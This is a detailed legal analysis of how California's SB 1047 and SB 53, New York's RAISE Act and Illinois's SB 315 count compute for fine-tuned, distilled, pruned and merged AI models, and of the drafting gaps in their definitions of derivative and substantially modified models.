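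**The $10 million floor.** The power to change the compute threshold raised a new worry among people who fine-tuned open-weight models. The bill set a $100 million minimum for training from scratch but none for fine-tuning, so a regulator could have lowered the threshold until it covered small companies and academics.

Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, described the amendments' remedy in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as a "permanent fine-tuning threshold". Anyone who spent less than $10 million on compute to fine-tune a covered model did not count as a developer and had no obligations, and no agency could change that figure.

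The August amendments also addressed successive fine-tuning by different people. An open-weight model may already have had an unknown amount of fine-tuning before its release. Suppose earlier modifiers had used 2.5 × 10^25 operations and a new one added 10^25. If the law added these together, the new modifier would exceed the threshold without being able to know it. Calvin explains that a person became a developer only by using the full threshold amount of compute alone. Companies might have split a large run between them to stay below the threshold, but Calvin expected ordinary common law standards to prevent that.

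### The gap for cheap fine-tuning

The August amendments put the $10 million condition in the definitions of both a covered model and a derivative. In the covered model definition, it protected small modifiers, as Calvin described. But the derivative definition was meant to cover fine-tuned copies that fell short of being new covered models, and the minimum cost excluded the cheapest of them.

In the enrolled text, the fine-tuning had to use a quantity of computing power "not exceeding" 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. The California Legislature's text of August 22 has the same words, and both versions repeat the cost condition in the clause that would have applied from 2027. Taken literally, the definitions sorted fine-tuned copies as follows.

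| Compute used in fine-tuning | Cost of $10 million or less | Cost above $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 × 10^25 operations | Neither class | Covered model derivative |
| 3 × 10^25 operations or more | Neither class | New covered model |

Under SB 1047, a hospital that spent $200,000 adapting a covered model to medical notes would have made neither a derivative nor a covered model. The same would have been true of someone who spent $500 on fine-tuning to remove the model's safeguards. If that person had instead removed them by editing the weights directly, without any training data, the result would have been a derivative at any cost, because the modification was unrelated to fine-tuning, even if both methods produced the same dangerous behavior.

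The exclusion also partly reopened the loophole that the committee had closed in June. The bill's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk applied only to the two classes. A developer could spend $1 million fine-tuning its model, instead of copying it onto new hardware, and argue that the released version belonged to neither class.

A literal reading of the bill could also break a chain of descent. Suppose one person fine-tunes a covered model for $1,000 and posts the result online, and a company then fine-tunes that version with 5 × 10^25 operations. The bill's definition of fine-tuning applied only to covered models and covered model derivatives, and under this reading the company started from neither. The company could argue that it had made no new covered model, even though it had used well over the threshold amount of computing power. A court might decide that the company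 had still fine-tuned a covered model through an intermediate step, but the text doesn't settle the point.

#### Whether the legislature meant it

The gap was probably a drafting mistake. The cost condition that caused it did not exist before August. In July, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) counted all copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations as derivatives. Calvin's account of the amendment is about who becomes a developer, and gives no reason to exclude cheaply fine-tuned copies from the original developer's duties. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to the amended bill, still defines a derivative as "a copy of or modified version of a covered model", but also notes that a person who fine-tunes for less than $10 million has no obligations. Both statements can be true if the modifier is exempt and the original developer remains responsible for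 the modified model, which seems to be what the sponsors wanted.

The bill had contained drafting errors before. In March, its definition of a covered model still included the phrase "in 2024", which, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, earlier amendments were meant to remove. Wiener agreed to take it out.

Published summaries of the final clause disagree with one another:

- Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024) repeats the wording of the bill, including the cost above $10 million.
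- Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling, reverses the compute limit. It describes fine-tuned derivatives as needing *at least* 3 × 10^25 operations, which is the test for a new covered model.
- Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, treats the compute line as an extra condition that a fine-tuned model has to meet "to become non-derivative". On that reading, every copy that fails either test remains a derivative.

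The last reading best fits the bill as a whole, but to adopt it a court would have had to ignore the cost condition in the derivative clause. The enrolled text offers some support for doing so, since it directs that the act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". But courts usually use liberal construction to choose between plausible readings, and "exceeds ten million dollars" has only one possible meaning.

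A regulator could also have relied on the clause on copies combined with other software. Nearly every model in use runs inside an application, so the regulator could have argued that a cheaply fine-tuned copy became a derivative as soon as someone put it into a chatbot. That reading would have made the limits on fine-tuned copies almost meaningless, and courts tend to avoid readings that leave part of a statute without effect. Because the governor vetoed the bill, no court will decide the question.

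The original developer's safety protocol would have had to describe how its tests assessed the risks of post-training modifications, a term that included fine-tuning regardless of cost.

#### Problems with the numbers

Because of the cost condition, the derivative clause would also have covered a narrower range of fine-tuning runs as computing prices fell. At Clark's lower estimate, $10 million bought about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, so the clause covered only runs between that amount and 3 × 10^25. Once prices had fallen by a little more than half, 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost less than $10 million, and no run could have met both the cost condition and the compute limit. Larger runs that cost $10 million or less would not have been covered either, because they failed the cost test for a new covered model.

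The definition of a covered model adjusted its dollar figures for inflation every year from 2026, but the definition of a derivative had no such provision. After 3% inflation, fine-tuning would have had to cost more than $10.3 million to create a new covered model. A run of 4 × 10^25 operations costing $10.2 million would then have produced neither a covered model, because it cost too little, nor a derivative, because it used too many operations. A run of exactly 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10.3 million would have put the model in both classes.

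All of these problems come from giving the lower class its own numerical thresholds. A safer clause would define it as the remainder: *a copy of a covered model that a person has fine-tuned, unless the resulting model is itself a covered model*. The $10 million floor would then appear only in the tests for a new covered model and its developer, where it would protect small modifiers while keeping their models within the original developer's responsibilities.

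### Models that a test of descent misses

The final text of SB 1047 listed four kinds of derivative, each a copy of a covered model. A student model trained from random weights on a teacher's answers contains no copy of the teacher, modified or not, so it was not a derivative, however closely it imitated the teacher.

Suppose a company has access to a covered model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, and has 4 × 10^25 operations of its own to use, worth about $28 million at Clark's lower price. If it uses them to fine-tune the model, it makes a new covered model and becomes a developer. If it uses them to train a student from scratch on the model's answers, the student is neither a covered model nor a derivative. The student may well be weaker, but the bill excluded it because of its starting weights, not its capabilities.

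For students that start from existing weights, coverage under the bill would have depended mainly on where those weights came from. A student built on a small open model outside the bill, as DeepSeek's R1 students were, would also have been outside it unless its own training passed the main threshold. A student built on a covered model would have been a fine-tuned copy of that model, subject to the compute and cost limits, regardless of which model taught it. A teacher pruned to a smaller size and retrained on its own earlier answers would also have been a fine-tuned copy.

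The early drafts might have covered distilled models. The April definition of a derivative model listed copies only as examples and excluded only models that were "entirely independently trained". A student model that learned from a teacher model's answers is not entirely independent of the teacher. However, derivative models were largely exempt at the time, so this reading would have relieved the student's developer of duties and left the teacher's developer to prevent misuse. In June, the committee limited the term to a closed list of copies, which ruled out this reading.

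The final text came closest to addressing distillation in its rules for the safety protocol. The developer had to describe how its tests addressed the possibility that someone would use a covered model to "create another covered model" in a way that could cause critical harm. Training a student model on the covered model's answers fits that description if the student is large enough to be a covered model itself. Most students are far smaller, and the bill required no such assessment for them unless they counted as modified copies.

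Distillation was already known in 2024, but the disputes that shaped the definition were about how long a developer should be responsible for open weights it had released. Descent is a reasonable test for that question because the developer chose to release the weights. It is harder to justify making a developer responsible for every student model trained on text from its ordinary commercial service, since it may not know who is collecting that text. Covering distillation would have required a separate rule that put duties on the student's developer. DeepSeek released the models it distilled from R1 about four months after the veto.

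A test of descent also requires the original to be a covered model. A company might take a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, and train it further with 3 × 10^25. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, but the result would not count as a fine-tuned covered model because the original was not covered. It could qualify only as a model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, and SB 1047 did not specify whether that phrase included both runs.

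## Counting later training toward one threshold: California's SB 53

SB 53 settles part of the question that SB 1047 left open. When a developer trains its own model further, the original and later training both count toward the threshold of 10^26 operations. The law is much simpler than SB 1047, with its two classes, because it has no category of derivatives and no separate threshold for fine-tuning. But the wording is unclear about models that several companies train in turn, and it apparently doesn't count the computing used to train a distilled model's teacher.

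### The counting rule

Section 22757.11(i)(1) of California's Business and Professions Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces online, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. Under paragraph (2), that total "shall include" operations from the original training run and from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

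For a single developer, counting later training toward the threshold closes the fine-tuning loophole that Pistillo and Villalobos described. The law also names reinforcement learning, without which a developer could have argued that its "training" ended with pretraining. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, also read the count as covering pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

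Quantizing or pruning a model doesn't lower its compute total under SB 53, because the computing that trained it has already been done. A heavily pruned version of a frontier model therefore still has the original's full count, even if it has lost much of its ability. In this respect, SB 53 covers more than the evidence on pruned models would justify.

A derived model can also fall outside the definition if it is no longer a foundation model. SB 53 limits that term to models trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A company that turns a frontier model into a tool for coding insurance claims could argue that the tool is no longer designed for generality. That argument is weaker if the tool still answers chemistry questions, as most fine-tuned models would.

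### Whose computing counts

Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and releases the weights, and an unrelated company adds 3 × 10^25. Whether SB 53 covers the resulting model depends on two definitions that support different answers.

Under the definition of a frontier model, the first company's computing probably counts toward the second company's version. Paragraph (2) mentions "the original training run" without specifying who carried it out. It connects only the later modifications to "the developer", and it refers to "a preceding foundation model" without requiring that the developer made that model. On that reading, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, and the second company has made a frontier model.

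One could also read the whole paragraph as describing a single developer that improves its own model in stages. The second company's count would then be 3 × 10^25, far below the threshold. The phrase "the developer" somewhat supports this reading, because SB 53 defines "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" but does not specify who "the developer" is.

The definition of "frontier developer" makes the single-developer reading less likely. It covers a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model "with respect to which the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold. If a model could become a frontier model only through one developer's own computing, anyone who trained one would automatically meet that condition, making it redundant. Courts prefer readings that give every phrase some effect. The condition makes sense if the legislature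 expected some people to train frontier models without using threshold-level computing themselves.

But the same condition appears to exempt the second company. It used 3 × 10^25 operations and the first company used 9 × 10^25, so neither meets the condition, and the frontier model has no frontier developer. SB 53 places its duties to publish and report on frontier developers, so nobody has to publish a transparency report for the model or tell the state about a serious incident involving it.

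A regulator who wanted to avoid this result could point to the end of the definition, which measures the person's computing against "the technical specifications found in subdivision (i)". Those specifications include the counting rule. If that rule attributes the original run to the new model, the regulator could argue that it also attributes the run to the new model's developer. This reading is strained, because the text still requires that "the person has used" the computing, and another company used the computing for the original run before the second company was involved.

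The consequences also weigh against counting the original model's computing toward every modifier's total. A hobbyist who fine-tuned an open-weight frontier model for an afternoon would become a frontier developer. The duties would be manageable, since a developer with less than $500 million in revenue only has to publish basic facts about its model and report serious incidents. But they could apply to thousands of people, and the legislature indicated in its findings that it wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier.

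People who modify a model would also struggle to find out whether the law applied to them. The June 2024 draft of SB 1047 required developers to give modifiers the information they needed to check. SB 53 doesn't, and its transparency reports don't have to state training compute. If a report exists, a modifier could infer that the developer considers its model a frontier model, but a model just below the threshold may have no report and no published compute figure.

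The legislative record helps only a little. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on September 11, describes a frontier developer as someone who trains or plans to train a frontier model and "has access to the level of compute required to meet that threshold". Under that description, a company with enough computing in its data center would qualify after a light fine-tuning run. The enacted text requires that the person used the computing or intends to, and a court would have little reason to replace "used" with "has access to". Still, the description suggests that the committee saw the developer's own resources as a separate condition.

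Read narrowly, paragraph (2) leaves another gap when three companies train a model one after another. The last company's total would exclude the middle company's fine-tuning, because it wasn't part of the original run and the last company didn't apply it. But the word "include" usually introduces an incomplete list, so a regulator could still argue for counting that fine-tuning under the general phrase "trained using".

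Corporate groups are a more practical concern. SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue together when deciding whether a frontier developer is a large one, but it has no similar rule for adding together the computing power they use. A parent company could have one subsidiary train a model to just under the threshold and another finish training it. An attorney general would probably argue that the parent had "initiated" both runs, or that the subsidiaries were acting as one person. Adding a sentence to the definition to count affiliates' computing together would make that argument unnecessary.

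A drafter who wants the model's full history to count could write: *the total includes all computing that any person used to train the model or an earlier model whose weights it inherited*. The definition of a developer would then need its own rule on how much computing a person must add before taking on duties. SB 53 has a problem because it applies the model's threshold to developers too. That threshold is a sensible minimum for someone who trains a model from scratch but very high for someone who modifies one.

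### What "material" limits

SB 53 refers to "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" but doesn't define "material". The phrase has two possible readings: either all fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count and only other kinds of change have to be material, or fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are examples of material modifications, so a trivial amount of either doesn't count. The word "any" favors the first reading, and "other" favors the second.

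The dispute hardly matters for a single small run, such as fine-tuning that adds 0.01% to the computing used to train the original model. It matters more for a developer whose model is close to the threshold and who updates it every few weeks. If each update is immaterial by itself, the developer could argue that the total never changes, even though a year of updates would have taken it past 10^26. Counting every update is safer for such a developer.

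The unlisted changes presumably include continued pretraining, retraining after pruning, and building a larger model from a smaller one's weights, all of which can use a great deal of computing power. Quantization uses so little that whether it counts as material makes no difference to the total.

Materiality also has no obvious unit. It could refer to the amount of computing or to the effect on the model's behavior, and a little computing can have a large effect, as when a modifier removes a model's refusals. For the count, the amount of computing makes more sense, since that is what the provision adds up. To the extent that SB 53 addresses changes in behavior, it does so through its separate rule on substantially modified versions.

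### Distilled and merged models

A student that starts from random weights has no "preceding foundation model". Its developer trains a new model without modifying the teacher, so the student's total apparently excludes the computing power used to train the teacher. The student counts as a frontier model only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

A regulator could reply that the list in paragraph (2) is open-ended and that the student was, in a loose sense, "trained using" the teacher's computing. That argument would cover too many models, because many companies now train on text that contains some AI-written material, intentionally or not, and all their models would inherit computing from the systems that wrote it.

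It is less clear whether the computing a teacher model uses during distillation counts toward the threshold. When DeepSeek made its R1 students, the teacher generated all its answers before the students' training began, which looks like preparing data. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores the student's answers throughout the run, so its computing is much harder to separate from training. A cautious developer would include it, though in most cases the amount is far too small to decide whether a student crosses the threshold. Training the teacher itself takes much more computing, but SB 53 leaves that out.

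If the student instead begins as a pruned copy of the teacher, the teacher's whole training run arguably counts toward the threshold. The teacher is then a preceding foundation model in the ordinary sense, and training the pruned copy on the teacher's answers is fine-tuning. A developer might object that pruning followed by heavy retraining creates a new model with its own "original" run, but SB 53 sets no point at which a modified model becomes a new one.

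The table sets out how the count appears to work, assuming that a model inherits computing other people used.

| Derived model | Computing that appears to count |
|---|---|
| Exact or quantized copy | The original's training |
| Fine-tuned version | The original's training plus the fine-tuning |
| Pruned and retrained version | The original's training plus the retraining |
| Student pruned from its teacher | The teacher's training plus the distillation |
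| Student built on a third model | The third model's training plus the distillation |
| Student built from random weights | The student's own training |
| Merged model | Unclear whether to add every parent's training |

It is unclear how paragraph (2) applies to merged models, because it refers to "the original training run" and "a preceding foundation model", both in the singular. Adding up the parents' totals would wrongly count the base model twice in the most common case, where the parents are fine-tuned versions of the same base. Counting the base once and adding each parent's fine-tuning seems closer to the purpose of the rule, though someone other than "the developer" may have fine-tuned the second parent.

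In distillation, the choice of starting weights can therefore determine whether a company has to report. Suppose a large developer sells a frontier model and wants a cheaper version. If its engineers prune the frontier model and retrain it, the smaller model counts as a frontier model and needs a transparency report. If they instead train a model of the same small size from random weights on the frontier model's answers, it needs no report, even though the two products could have similar abilities.

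xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which the company wrote to comply with SB 53, describes security measures against large-scale distillation of a model's reasoning, on the grounds that distillation can quickly reproduce advanced capabilities with far less computing than the original needed. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out that DeepSeek's models fall below SB 53's threshold, although testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

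### New reports for "substantially modified" versions

Section 22757.12(c), as AGORA reproduces it, also requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model".

The report must list the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on those uses. A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. A developer can include all of this in the system card it already publishes with a model.

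SB 53 doesn't define "substantially". It requires each large frontier developer to describe in its framework how it "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The developer must follow that description, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer that fails to meet its reporting duties. But the developer can change the description if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

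This arrangement has one advantage over the count: a developer can base its criterion on something other than computing. It could promise a new report whenever an update raises the model's score on a biological weapons test or lowers the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. Either criterion would cover a fine-tuning run that used little computing but made the model more dangerous. However, SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the criterion, and a developer could try to limit new reports to releases with a new model name.

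The rule has several gaps:

- Only large frontier developers need a framework. A smaller frontier developer has to report on substantially modified versions without any document that defines them, and must rely on the ordinary meaning of the words.
- Only deployment triggers a report. If a developer modifies a model and uses it solely inside the company, it owes no transparency report, although a large developer must send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.
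- A student trained from random weights isn't a modified version of its teacher, so this rule doesn't make up for the teacher's absence from the count.

The text also refers to "an existing frontier model", which need not be the developer's own. Read literally, this would require a company that is already a frontier developer because of its own model to publish a report if it released a substantially modified version of a rival's open-weight frontier model. A company that had never trained a frontier model could release the same version without a report. That difference is hard to justify by risk, but it arises because the duty applies only to frontier developers. The framework provision covers only how a developer determines when "its frontier models" are substantially modified, so the company might have no written criterion for modifications to the rival's model.

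SB 53 uses similar phrases for different purposes. "Material modifications" to a model add to its computing total, while a "material modification" to a framework triggers the 30-day publication rule. Neither phrase defines a "substantially modified" model, which requires a new report. Courts usually presume that a legislature means different things when it uses different words, so a round of fine-tuning can count toward 10^26 without being large enough to require a new report.

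#### What published frameworks contain

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective June 30, plans a full risk assessment of the company's frontier models at least once a year. Between those assessments, xAI "may" run smaller evaluations to decide whether it needs more safeguards or an updated evaluation report. The framework lists four possible triggers:

1. the release of an updated model
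2. a serious incident
3. a use of the model, or an integration into xAI's systems, that materially increases risk
4. reason to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has materially changed.

These triggers are broader than SB 53 in one way, because a new integration can prompt an evaluation even if the weights stay the same. But the list does not specify how large an update has to be, and "may" commits xAI to very little. The list's terminology follows the European Union's code of practice, so it is unclear whether xAI would use the same triggers to decide when California requires a new transparency report. xAI was no more exact in its December 2025 framework, where it said it may share benchmark results "upon new major releases" without explaining what makes a release major.

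Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework, the document that would show its compliance with the law. The announcement also summarizes the company's proposal for a federal law, under which developers would update their system cards "if models are substantially modified". "Substantially modified" is SB 53's phrase, and the announcement gives no number or test for deciding when a model meets that description.

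Criteria this loose would make it hard to prove that a developer failed to publish a required report. Anyone judging a particular release should start with the framework in force on the release date, because the developer may have revised it since. A drafter who wants a firmer rule could still let the developer set the criterion but require it to be measurable, such as a specified change in score on a named test.

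### From a developer's models to frontier models

An earlier version of SB 53 would have covered many more derived models. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 16 hearing, describes the bill as it stood that month. The bill would have applied to any "large developer", meaning anyone who had trained or begun to train at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The developer's duties would have extended to all its foundation models, however much computing each one had used.

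A small model that such a company distilled from its largest one would therefore have needed a transparency report. The company could exclude models that posed no material catastrophic risk from its safety protocol, but it had to explain publicly how it excluded them. The bill already required reports on substantially modified versions, and that duty also applied to all foundation models.

This approach made the details of the count much less important, because a regulator would have had to establish only that a company had crossed the threshold once. Coverage would not have depended on a later model's ancestry or on whether its developer had distilled, pruned or fine-tuned it. The approach would still have missed an outsider who distilled a frontier model without ever training one, but it would have covered the companies with the easiest access to frontier teacher models.

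The committee's analysis for the September 11 hearing lists "Excluding foundation models that do not meet the compute threshold" among the amendments that narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The revenue threshold for the heaviest duties also rose, from the $100 million the committee had proposed in July to $500 million. With those models excluded, coverage depended on each model's own compute total, and therefore on what counted toward it. The analysis's summary of the new definitions gives the 10^26 figure but doesn't mention the counting rule, so it doesn't clarify who "the developer" is.

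If the attorney general had found that developers well behind the frontier might create substantial catastrophic risk, the July version would also have required the attorney general to send the legislature a proposal for managing it. The enacted law dropped that role and instead has the state's Department of Technology review the definitions every year. Its section on incidents still covers frontier developers' other foundation models, but it only encourages developers to report incidents involving them.

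The September analysis uses "frontier" in its everyday sense, which differs from the legal one. It lists DeepSeek's R1 as a modern frontier model, alongside models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. By the estimate given earlier, pretraining R1's base model took about a thirtieth of the computing that the bill required for a frontier model.

### The same wording in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have adopted California's counting rule, so all three states share its ambiguities. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which replaces the first RAISE Act, repeats California's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer almost word for word, along with the rule on substantially modified versions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, has the same counting and reporting rules.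 According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as New York's.

Both states added a definition of "person", which SB 53's own list of definitions lacks, and it includes any "group of persons acting in concert". This could close the gap for corporate groups. If two subsidiaries deliberately split a training run, a regulator could treat them as one person and add their computing together. The definition wouldn't help with unrelated companies that modify an open-weight model one after another without coordinating.

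Illinois also shortened the definition of a frontier developer by dropping California's words about what "the person has used, or intends to use." The Illinois definition covers a person who trains a frontier model, or initiates its training, "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model. The natural reading is still that the person must use that much computing power. But a regulator could argue more easily than in California that the phrase describes the total used to train the model. Someone who modified a model would then be a frontier developer if the total for their version passed 10^26.

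Illinois legislators briefly tried to settle the question. On May 19, 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which added two sentences about modified and derivative versions. Under the first, the person who originally trained a frontier model would not be a "frontier developer" when an unaffiliated person created such a version. Under the second, the unaffiliated person would be one only if they met the definition's requirements for the new version. On May 21, Edly-Allen filed another amendment that deleted both sentences, and the final act contains neither.

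Read literally, the deleted sentence about the original developer was not limited to the modified version, so a company could have argued that it stopped being a frontier developer altogether as soon as a stranger fine-tuned its model. The deleted sentence about modifiers referred back to the main definition but left unclear whether the computing used to train the original model counted as the modifier's. The amendment that removed these sentences gives no reason, so the deletion proves little about what the legislature wanted.

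Summaries of the Illinois act leave out wording that these disputes depend on. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists the kinds of later training that count but omits the words "the developer applies". Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists only the original run and "any material modifications", a description that would exclude minor fine-tuning the statute may include.

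In Illinois, developers must report on substantially modified versions from January 1, 2027, but large developers don't need a framework explaining what "substantially modified" means until January 1, 2028. Until then, companies that already have a California framework can use its criterion. From 2028, Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit of large developers' compliance, which neither California nor New York requires. The auditor will have to examine whether a developer applied its own criterion correctly.

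New York made changes that could matter more. It requires developers' frameworks to describe "in detail" how they handle each required subject, including how they decide that a model is substantially modified, while California requires only a description of the developer's approach. New York also gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules under the act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) contrasts this with California's law, which grants no such general power.

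The same alert says that companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. That exclusion covers most businesses, but not a company that trains someone else's model further. The department could address such companies by rule, for instance by specifying whose computing counts and which modifications are material. It would have less freedom with student models trained from random weights. The statute counts changes to "a preceding foundation model", so a rule that added the teacher's training to the student's total would be hard to reconcile with it.

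## Naming distillation with a cost floor: New York's RAISE Act

New York's first RAISE Act, S. 6953-B, covered some distilled models regardless of their starting weights. A student counted as a frontier model if its teacher was large enough and its own training cost more than $5 million. Only companies that had spent over $100 million on frontier models owed any duties, despite critics' warnings that the clause would burden startups. The clause therefore applied mainly to the smaller models that the largest developers made from their own flagships. It did not cover most outsiders who copied a rival's model, and several of its phrases would have been hard to apply.

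### What counted as distillation

The New York State Senate's signed text defined a frontier model in two ways. Paragraph (a) covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. Paragraph (b) covered a model "produced by applying knowledge distillation" to a frontier model "as defined in paragraph (a)", if the new model's compute cost exceeded $5 million.

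The act defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model "with similar or equivalent capabilities". Training on output alone met the definition, even if the smaller model's developer had neither the larger model's weights nor its owner's permission.

**"Supervised learning technique."** In supervised learning, a developer shows the model examples with correct answers and adjusts its weights to bring its own answers closer to them. Fine-tuning a student on a teacher's written answers, as DeepSeek did with R1, clearly qualifies. Reinforcement learning usually doesn't, because the model gets a score for its own attempt instead of an answer to copy. A developer could therefore have used a frontier model to grade a student's attempts and argued that this wasn't distillation. But fine-tuning the student on only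 the highest-graded attempts would have been supervised learning, even with the same grades.

On-policy distillation, where the student writes the answers and the teacher scores every token, is harder to classify. A regulator would say that the teacher's probabilities serve as the right answers, while a developer would say that scoring a model's own attempts is reinforcement learning. The word "any" doesn't settle the dispute, because it covers only supervised techniques. A drafter could avoid the problem by deleting "supervised".

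The act didn't specify how to measure whether a model is "smaller." The number of weights is the obvious measure, but many large models use only some of their weights at a time. R1 has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion of them for each token, while its largest student has 70 billion and uses them all. The student has fewer weights in total, but it would count as larger if size were measured by computation per token. Outsiders may also be unable to compare sizes, because companies often keep the size of their closed models secret.

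The definition excluded a student model as large as its teacher, however closely it imitated the teacher. It also excluded a new flagship model trained on the outputs of a smaller predecessor, although paragraph (a) would have covered most new flagships anyway.

The phrase "similar or equivalent capabilities" could describe either the aim of the training or its result. If it describes the result, a student that turns out weak doesn't count as a product of distillation, which would have been a useful filter. R1's smallest student would clearly fall short, and the one with 32 billion weights would probably qualify. The one with 8 billion reached between 60% and 69% of the teacher's scores, but the act set no percentage, named no test and gave no agency the job of choosing one.

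Comparing a student with its teacher is also a poor way to judge danger. As teachers improve, a student can fall further behind its teacher and still be more capable than an older frontier model. A student could match its teacher in virology but be much worse at everything else. Its developer could then argue that the models' capabilities weren't similar overall, even though the student had kept the ability that mattered most.

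In another respect the definition was too broad, because it didn't require the student's ability to come from the teacher's output. Suppose a large developer spends $40 million training a medium-sized model, almost entirely on ordinary text, and adds a few thousand examples generated by its flagship model. If the new model's capabilities are similar to the flagship's, it meets every part of the definition. Developers often use a stronger model's answers this way, so a literal reading could have covered much of a large company's product line. A regulator would have had to decide how much teacher output is needed before distillation has "produced" a model.

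Because the teacher had to meet paragraph (a), a model distilled from another distilled model was usually exempt. Suppose a company distilled a $300 million model into a medium-sized one for $20 million, then distilled that into a small one for $8 million. The medium-sized model would have been a frontier model under paragraph (b), but the small one would not, because its teacher didn't meet paragraph (a).

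Some such limit was necessary, or coverage would have extended to every later generation of models. But because the clause stopped after one generation, a developer could easily avoid it by putting an intermediate model between its flagship and its product. The developer would have had to keep the flagship's own answers out of the product's training data, and a regulator would have found it hard to check whether it had.

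The $100 million condition also excluded some strong teacher models. At Jack Clark's lower price, a model trained with 1.3 × 10^26 operations would have met the compute threshold but cost too little to qualify, so anyone could have distilled it without producing a frontier model. The same is true of the many Claude models that Anthropic trained in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations.

### What the $5 million had to cover

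The act defined compute cost as the price of the computing used in "the final training run of a model". The developer had to price it at average published rates for cloud computing in the United States at the start of training. The act didn't define "final training run", which could mean either of two things:

- the last stage of training, such as a closing round of reinforcement learning
- the whole of the successful attempt, as opposed to earlier experiments and failed runs.

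If "compute cost" meant the cost of the last training stage alone, paragraph (a) would have covered almost no models. A model with $150 million of pretraining and $30 million of reinforcement learning would have had a compute cost of only $30 million, below the $100 million threshold. A court would probably have avoided that result by counting every stage that contributed to the finished model. But a developer of distilled models would have had an incentive to argue for the narrow reading. If it spent $40 million on distillation and then $50,000 on a last round of safety training, only the $50,000 would have counted, putting the student far below the floor for distilled models.

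Even on the broader reading, the definition doesn't make clear which training counts as part of a student's run. If the student starts from someone else's open-weight model, the original pretraining probably doesn't count, because the definition refers to "the person doing the training". If so, all of R1's students cost far less than the floor.

As under SB 53, it is unclear whether the teacher's computing counts in on-policy distillation. In New York, the answer could have determined whether some students exceeded the cost floor, because the teacher can use more computing than the student. Running a model takes about two operations per weight per token, compared with six for training. A teacher ten times the student's size therefore uses about 20 operations to score a token for every 6 the student uses to learn from it. If the student's share costs $2 million, the teacher's costs about $6.7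 million, and the student would exceed the floor only if the teacher's share counted.

Some summaries changed the meaning of the floor. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) applies the $5 million to the compute costs of the distillation technique, but the act applied it to the compute cost "for such model". Suppose a developer spends $20 million on compute to pretrain a student from random weights, then $1 million to train it on a frontier model's answers. The distillation cost is below the floor, but the model's total compute cost of $21 million is above it.

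A drafter who wants to reuse the clause could define the cost as *the market price of all computing, including the teacher's, used in any stage of training that contributed to the released weights*. That wording would settle the questions about stages and teachers, but the drafter would still have to decide whether to include pretraining that another company paid for.

### How the floor got into the clause

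Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the Assembly bill, A. 6453, on March 5, 2025. *NY State Has a New Frontier Model Bill (+quick takes)*, a post from the same day, called the bill's treatment of distilled models its biggest difference from earlier SB 1047-style bills. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the matching Senate bill on March 27.

New York gives each amended version of a bill, called a print, a new letter. According to Open States, which tracks legislation, the Senate's A print appeared on June 3 and its B print on June 9, three days before the legislature passed the bill. Open States also shows that the Assembly had an A print by May 16. The table covers the Senate prints and the 2026 replacement.

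| Text | Distilled models | Where the $5 million appears | What "compute cost" covers | Yearly outside audit | Maximum fine, first and later violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 6953, as introduced | Frontier models at any cost | Definition of "large developer" | Computing used in training | Yes | 5% and 15% of the developer's total compute cost |
| S. 6953-A | Frontier models at any cost | Definition of "large developer" | Computing used in training | Yes | $10 million and $30 million |
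| S. 6953-B, signed | Frontier models above $5 million | Distillation clause | The final training run | No | $10 million and $30 million |
| S. 8828, replacement | Not mentioned | Nowhere | Term not used | No | $1 million and $3 million |

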